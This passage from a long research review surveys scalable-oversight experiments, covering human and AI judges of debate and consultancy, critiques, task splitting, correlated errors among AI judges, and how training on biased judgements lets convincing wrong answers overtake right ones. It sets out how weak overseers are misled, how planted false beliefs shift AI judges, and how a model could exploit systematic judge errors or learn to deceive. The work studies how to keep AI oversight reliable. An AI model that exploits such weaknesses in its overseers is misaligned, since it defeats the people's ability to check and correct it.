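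A rough calculation shows that accepting the assistant's answer whenever they didn't know their own could account for the participants' whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%. If they instead accept the assistant's answer on the rest, and the assistant is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 76%. The participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant.

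The close match does not prove that people used this strategy. People may have sent more messages about some questions simply because they found them hard, and the assistant may have been less accurate on those same questions. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the results. If it did, the advantage would shrink as models had more knowledge, because a person's answers add nothing when the model already has all the information the person has.

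There was no sign of this pattern in the story questions. Participants could not have known the answers in advance, and some checked the assistant's claims by asking for a quotation and finding it in the text. This kind of checking could still work with a more knowledgeable model, as long as the person can see the source.

### Chatting with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again, which took about seven minutes. Half of them read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each option. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so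 someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%), which was significantly below the model's 75%. Final accuracy was 73% (69% to 77%) for participants who had read both arguments and 69% (65% to 73%) for those who hadn't. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase the gain in accuracy.

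These averages combine two opposite effects. The model got 192 of the 768 questions wrong, and participants answered 72 (37.5%) of these correctly. However, the overall score implies that they gave wrong answers to about 103 (18%) of the 576 questions the model got right.

When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not (p < 0.001). The researchers found no matching loss when the model was right. The arguments also made people more cautious. After the chat, the typical participant's odds on the model's answer had grown about threefold with the arguments and fivefold without them. However, the gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis, and a planned test of whether the arguments made people's confidence follow the model's correctness more closely found no significant effect.

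In 20 of the 72 cases where participants caught the model's mistake, the model supported the right answer during the chat although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

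The experiment cannot separate shared errors from momentary lapses, because nobody answered the same question twice under the same conditions.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The second experiment gave people more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a participant who always accepted its answer would again have scored 75%.

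Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. For the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, one question was about the exact meaning of the word translated as "cry".

The guide questions did not help. People who received them scored 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between individuals, and the others scored 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 (p = 0.19). The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from these figures, runs from about 3 points worse to 1 point better. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the guide questions. Among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus for each right answer, the guide questions made no significant difference.

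After doing their own research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research provided some useful information. But if people weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average as they gather more of it. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, so unusually misleading sources could explain part of the increase.

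Participants' explanations point to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Many treated finding nothing against the model's answer as evidence for it. One wrote that the AI must be correct because no information "specifically disputed" the answer. The guide questions were also often poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the guide questions for the 12 wrong answers would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

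Among the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer, confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose after research. Confirmation bias is therefore a systematic error that greater effort may not correct. More time can even strengthen it if people spend that time looking for supporting evidence.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the same answer made people's mistakes more alike.

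Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to the simple protocols they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither experiment included a debate with several rounds of rebuttal.

### Debate with judges who hold strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses and bacteria than surgical masks.

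In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
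| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of this difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.2). If sessions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6 to 24 points for mainstream judges and −4 to 14 for sceptical ones. The true intervals are probably wider, because each judge took part in several sessions. A direct test of whether the advantage of debate depended on judges' prior beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

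Consultancy did the most harm when a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges kept their right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions, and sceptical judges in 60.9%. In a debate, the judge also heard the case for the right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of all debate sessions.

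Debate was less successful at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who were wrong at first, 61.5% of those with low initial confidence switched to the right answer, but only 33.3% of those with high initial confidence did. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident mistakes, which was not significantly different from debate. Debate could therefore often fail to correct a confident mistake that many judges share.

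The experiment was a weaker test of biased judging than its design suggests. Sceptics and mainstream judges had opposing views about the pandemic, but they were about equally accurate on these claims before hearing any arguments. The results therefore do not show how debate performs when prior beliefs push most judges towards the wrong answer.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Rahman and colleagues report a clear benefit from debate, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing arguments for both sides. Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in how often the advisers were right. Rahman and colleagues' consultants were right in 49% of sessions (218 of 448), while the models in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments were right 75% of the time.

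Judges responded to good and bad advice in almost the same way in the two studies. The following table shows the results for consultancy on COVID-19 claims and for the chats with GPT-3.5. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show what judges would score with an adviser that was right half or three quarters of the time.

| | Judge accuracy when adviser is right | Judge accuracy when adviser is wrong | Score if adviser is right 50% of the time | Score if adviser is right 75% of the time |
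|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 37.5% | 60% | 71% |
| COVID-19 consultancy | 84% | 37% | 61% | 72% |
| Always accepting the advice | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

If the adviser had been right 75% of the time, Rahman and colleagues' judges would have scored about 72% in consultancy, slightly above the 70.1% they reached with debate. The two scores would be equal if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. This assumes that judges would respond to each piece of advice in the same way. If they knew the adviser was usually right, they might trust it more, which would bring their score closer to 75%.

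The studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Debate can protect judges from an adviser that is often wrong, and arguments for both sides also helped in the GPT-3.5 experiment when the model was wrong. Neither study shows that judges who use debate are more accurate than a good model's own answers. Rahman and colleagues did not compare debate with accepting the answer GPT-4o would have chosen.

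Real differences remain between the experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debaters could rebut each other and judges could question both sides. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people read one fixed argument for each side and then chatted with a single model. The topics also differed, since people have opinions about masks and vaccines but seldom about Lojban grammar.

### Critiques and evidence

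Critiques are one kind of AI help that recursive reward modelling could use. McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that finds mistakes in AI-written code. Jain and colleagues describe the result as mixed, because CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Shah and colleagues warn that an assistant which gives the rater an answer with a persuasive explanation could lead the rater to defer every time, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

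Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's output cause this over-reliance. They divided fact-checkers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different part or arrangement of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of them.

Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved average accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the AI was right, but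 did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

One group saw two complete AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This one-turn debate neither misled people when the AI's own verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate.

In a later round, after raters had gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult ones. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004). Assistance that helps beginners may therefore need testing again once they become skilled.

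In this study, a method other than debate was more accurate than deferring to the AI. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict on the sentences where it was confident and used a majority vote of people with evidence on the other 280. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It worked because people were likely to do better than the AI on the sentences where it was less confident.

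That condition may not hold on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar combination with more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right, so the researchers could not use it to decide which cases to send to people.

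### Splitting questions into subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested a simple version of amplification, in which a person answers some subtasks and an AI answers the others:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence.
3. A person answers the subtasks on which its confidence is below 0.8, and can also change its other answers.
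4. GPT-5-mini combines the answers into a final one.

The researchers used this method on questions where the AI was least confident. The table compares the method's answers with the majority answer of people working alone and with the AI's own answer.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a search | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
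| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

The gains were measured on very few questions, and the 10-point improvement on factual questions amounts to two more right answers out of 20. On the stories, the method did no better than the AI alone, and the AI passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so the improvement there probably came from the AI rather than from better human judgement.

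The method got all 17 deception questions wrong, which suggests a true accuracy below about 20% even with so few questions. The AI had created subtasks about the topic of each conversation instead of whether the AI system in it was behaving suspiciously. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, the subtasks dealt with the gardening advice, so a person could answer them all correctly without considering whether the system was deceptive.

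This failure is a systematic error in the protocol, so more or better human answers to the same subtasks would not correct it. In amplification, a later model trained on such answers could learn to leave out the same question.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) revised the method so that the AI first states the overall aim and explains how each subtask relates to it. They also tested a second kind of help, which showed raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short explanation. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including some about deception, unsafe actions and bias. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question.

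Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three possible answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But people who had help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's three possible answers. On questions that Google's Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's answers and 11.5 points with Gemini's subtasks.

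Help from an AI can thus leave a human panel's average accuracy unchanged while making the panel less useful as a check on that AI. Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, the drop was large enough with both kinds of help that over-reliance is a plausible explanation.

The details of the sessions fit that explanation. On one set of questions about deception, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one. They could not see which answer the AI preferred. The AI also often left people little to do on subtasks. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks.

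### The number of judges and the variety of questions

Several of these experiments collected more than one answer per question, so their results show how much a vote improves on one person's answer. None was designed to compare panels of different sizes or to vary the questions about a single point. In the table below, the exam and story results come from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the search and deception results from Xu and colleagues, and the fact-checking result from Jain and colleagues.

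| Task | One person | Vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% | 8.8 |
| Exam questions, with assistant | 75.4% | 78.0% | 2.6 |
| Stories, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% | 1.4 |
| Stories, with assistant | 76.8% | 86.0% | 9.2 |
| Factual questions that need a search, alone | 58.5% | 69.4% | 10.9 |
| Detecting deception, alone | 64.5% | 65.8% | 1.3 |
| Difficult fact-checking, with evidence | 75.1% | 84.5% | 9.4 |

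The exam and story votes combined four people's judgments and gave more weight to those of confident people. Xu and colleagues used three people per question, and Jain and colleagues usually used more.

Voting improved accuracy in every row, so some of the errors were noise. On exam questions, it helped less when everyone used the same assistant than when people worked alone, perhaps because the assistant led them to the same mistakes. On the stories, voting helped more when people used the assistant. People working alone often had to guess, while separate chats with the assistant may have found different parts of the text. With only 100 questions in each condition, either pattern could be partly chance.

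The deception result combines 184 questions from three sets. Voting made no difference on one set and slightly reduced accuracy on another. This could mean people tend to miss the same deceptive behaviour, but there are too few questions to rule out a moderate benefit from voting.

Shi and colleagues came closest to comparing panel sizes, though by accident. For one set of factual questions, their records at first included about seven answers per question from people without help and about three from people with help. The larger panels were more accurate, which made the help look harmful. Once the researchers removed the extra answers, the help appeared to improve accuracy. Researchers comparing protocols can therefore mistake the benefit of extra judges for a benefit of the protocol.

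The experiment by Recchia and colleagues is better suited to studying panel size, because all 106 people answered the same 48 questions. Researchers could draw panels of different sizes from the published data and see where extra judges stop helping. Recchia and colleagues report only individual accuracy, but in their statistical model, the confidence people placed in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). Errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, which may limit what a larger panel can correct.

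There is even less evidence about asking varied questions. Xu and colleagues' subtasks were different questions, but each covered a separate part of the problem, so one answer could not be used to check another. In the 2022 exam experiment, some participants asked the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, and found that this exposed inconsistencies. However, the experiment did not test varying the questions put to people. A direct test would ask one panel of people the same question many times and another panel several different questions about the same point, collecting the same total number of answers from each.

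## Experiments with AI models as judges

Researchers would need many thousands of human answers to compare panel sizes and different questions properly, so they often use a weaker AI model as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to AI models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, far more than the number of judgements they could have collected from people. Researchers can also show the same debate to a different judge, give a judge a false belief, and compare every verdict with a known answer.

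AI judges make different mistakes from people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which twelve AI models judged 1,460 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. Even when all twelve preferred the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. A single human vote is noisy, so the models were not necessarily wrong when the voter disagreed, but their unanimity did not reliably predict a person's choice.

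### An early comparison across nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judges, which were a copy of itself and three weaker models. They used nine tasks, each with 128 two-option questions. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

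Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy with assigned sides was a weak baseline, as in the human experiments. Debate compared less well with judges answering the question on their own. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when they could read the article. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, did not significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge and the copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than they were on their own.

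In another comparison, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. With debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

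### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

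The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The table shows how many more points (hundredths of macro-F1) judges scored with debate than with consultancy. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of their responses.

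| Debaters → judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
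| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate failed to help in the last two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked less after receiving a critique, and tended to summarise it instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge verifies its claims, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings.

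The critic corrected different biases in different judges. Showing Qwen3.5-35B the critic's opening statement along with the solution, rather than the solution alone, cut its acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and hardly changed its rate for right ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was too strict when it saw only the solution, and adding the critic's statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

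In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. They therefore picked up most of its accuracy, but probably also many of its mistakes, which were mostly approvals of wrong solutions. Because the critic was a copy of the proposer, it may also have missed errors that the proposer was prone to make.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Full debates led to the same verdict as a single critique in 94% to 99% of cases in these three pairings. The next table gives the macro-F1 in each condition for the programming tasks, including a test in which the judge was as strong as the debaters.

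| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B judging Qwen3.5-122B | gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| Solution and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.777 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.769 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.787 |

With the stronger judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3, because the judge did much better without a critic. When the researchers simplified Qwen3.5-35B's instructions by no longer telling it to be sceptical of the proposer's defence and to construct its own checks, its consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. Part of debate's original advantage had therefore come from instructions that made consultancy worse. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

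### Mistakes in the answer key

These comparisons depend on correct reference answers. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve wrong code 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the code. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions for the result. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, which counted as the judge's mistake. A largely automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

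A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a flawed proof because of a step that is actually sound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts identified the specific errors. Researchers can use them to test whether a critic found the real flaw, and to choose models that are weak enough in a subject to stand in for non-expert judges.

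### Why judge accuracy can mislead

As with human judges, an AI judge who believes everything can be very accurate while giving the system it judges no incentive to be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD), which is how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

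ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero. A negative ASD means the system scores higher when it argues for the false answer.

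The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. Debate between identical systems that speak simultaneously is an exception, because the judge sees the same arguments whichever side a given system is on. In that case, ASD and judge accuracy measure essentially the same thing.

For consultancy they can give opposite rankings, as the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues illustrates. Consultants persuaded the judge 84% of the time when they were right and 63% of the time when they were wrong, so telling the truth gained them 21 percentage points. In debates, the true side won 70.1% of the time and the false side 29.9%, a difference of 40 points. A consultant who was right three quarters of the time would have made judges slightly more accurate than debate did, but would have had only about half as much to gain from being truthful. (This calculation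 uses the share of judges persuaded in place of log probabilities.)

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. In some tests, the AI systems it judged had a calculator but the judge did not. Debate gave the systems the strongest incentive to tell the truth. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the system for agreeing with what the judge already believed, possibly because questioning a single adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. The systems argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and a system that had learned to deceive might be more persuasive.

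### Wider gaps in ability

Besides general ability, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* rates each model's skill in a particular game. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge, who wins by choosing the true answer. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. This is expected if greater ability helps debaters argue for the false answer about as much as for the true one. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, ability made little difference to either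 rating.

As the gap in general ability grows, the projected success rate for debate falls towards 50%, which is the rate a judge would achieve by guessing at random. The 51.7% projected for a gap of 400 points is barely better than guessing. In the other three games, random play almost never wins, so their projected success rates of about 10% cannot be compared directly with the rate for debate.

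The projections hold only if the ratings keep following the fitted lines. The researchers also set aside the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true, so the results provide little evidence about how systematic bias would change as the gap grew.

### Judges with planted beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested bias directly by telling AI judges to hold a true or false belief about a topic. One false belief, for example, was that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge then chose between two specific claims about the topic, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers collected more than 75,000 AI judgements on 100 pairs of claims.

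Debate can shrink or grow the same bias, depending on the judge. It slightly strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given, raising the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. With false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Random errors would also push both figures towards 50%. Flipping about 20% of the verdicts at random would have produced the first change, and flipping about 13% the second.

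None of these experiments flipped verdicts at random, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a difference of 40 points. If 10% of its verdicts are reversed at random, it accepts 74% and 42%, a difference of 32 points. In general, reversing a fraction f of verdicts multiplies the difference by 1 − 2f, so true claims keep some advantage if f is below one half. A planted false belief can remove that advantage completely, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.

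People improved more than most of the AI judges in the same study. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Without planted false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but four other commercial models showed no significant change and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison is uneven because the commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. A model told to hold a false belief may also keep it because of the instruction, whereas a person with a real misconception has no such instruction.

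AI judges may still help researchers find arguments that mislead people, as they did when Liu and colleagues selected their manipulative debates.

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Accuracy does not show whether a judge has trouble telling true claims from false ones or is simply too willing to accept claims. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory. If a judge accepts a share H of true claims and a share F of false claims, then

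- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell true from false. A negative c means a tendency to accept, and a positive c means a tendency to reject.

Suppose one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. If half the claims are true, both judges are right 75% of the time. Both also have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.53, but their bias (c) is −0.51 for the first and +0.51 for the second. Making the first judge stricter or the second more lenient until the bias is gone would raise that judge's accuracy to about 78%. Any further improvement would require better evidence or skill.

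In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small AI judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. This suggests that they tend to accept answers, but the proportion also depends on how many wrong answers they saw. Measuring this tendency therefore requires both the rate at which judges accept wrong answers and the rate at which they reject correct ones.

An untested proposal would apply signal detection theory to human judges in debates. Judges would rate the truth of each sub-claim and their confidence in that rating before choosing a winner, which would give many measurements per debate. One debater would use data on human psychology to learn how to exploit judges' biases, and another model would try to flag its manipulative sub-claims. Nobody knows whether a model could reliably flag such sub-claims in free-form arguments.

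Response bias is also narrower than systematic error. A judge who wrongly rejects all small studies and wrongly accepts all large ones may have no overall tendency to accept or reject. The analysis would show low sensitivity, as it would for an inattentive judge. To tell the two judges apart, researchers would need to repeat the same questions or analyse each kind of claim separately.

### Shared errors among AI judges

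Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for whether the same company had made them.

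Shared errors also distort judges' scores. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

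Kohli tested a panel of nine models and found it was worth about two independent judges. The panel did little better than its best member on one set of language questions and worse on two others. On the first set, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions but were right on only 90.9% of these. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Standard ways of combining votes, such as giving more weight to the more accurate judges, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

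Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one judge of that kind. Some of these errors may reflect unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that panels of judges from different model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

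Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven. However, they had planted false beliefs in just under or just over half the judges on each panel, so the vote depended largely on which belief had the majority. The result shows that adding judges does not help when the new ones are as biased as the old, but the experiment did not test panels whose members err independently.

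Discussion improved accuracy only when the judges were different models. In panels of seven, it raised the average accuracy of mixed groups from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of groups of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the identical groups, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected mistaken ones. Requiring panels of three identical models to agree made them significantly less accurate. When most of the judges on a panel held a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, because a single misinformed judge sometimes persuaded the other two.

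## What training does with noisy and biased judgements

Training can make a judge's errors matter far more than their frequency suggests, because it shifts the model toward answers that judges approve of. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, but if judges consistently overrate some kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give that kind more often.

Suppose judges reverse 20% of their verdicts at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so right answers stay ahead. More generally, suppose judges accept a share a of wrong answers and reject a share b of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects their mistakes. The average reward is

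E[r] = a + (1 − a − b) × r*

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this formula in a review of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers. The factor J = 1 − a − b is the gap between right and wrong answers. While J is above zero, right answers earn more. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

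Now suppose that half of a model's answers are right and judges accept 70% of them. Another 48% are plainly wrong, and judges accept 10% of those. The last 2% are wrong but convincing, and judges accept 90%. The judges' overall error rate is about 22% and J is 0.57, nearly the same as with the random reversals. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest expected approval, the result is a convincing wrong answer whenever the 100 include one, which happens with probability

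1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Training produces the same result more gradually. In a simple model, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. The convincing wrong answers start out 1/25 as common as right ones and overtake them in the 13th round. With random reversals, right answers that start at 1% of the total make up 72% after four rounds.

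Christiano observed that an overseer who fails at random 1% of the time shifts the reward by at most 0.01. Even that shift could reverse the order of two plans that deserve rewards of 0.700 and 0.695. The limit holds only if the overseer has the same 1% chance of failing on every action. An overseer who always fails on the same 1% of actions can shift the reward for those actions by as much as 1. Christiano added that imperfect training may leave an agent with some chance of making a bad decision.

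### The available reward and the true reward

Anthropic writes R for the reward fallible annotators give and R* for the reward a correct judge would give. Whether a model can exploit the error, R − R*, depends on the kind of error.

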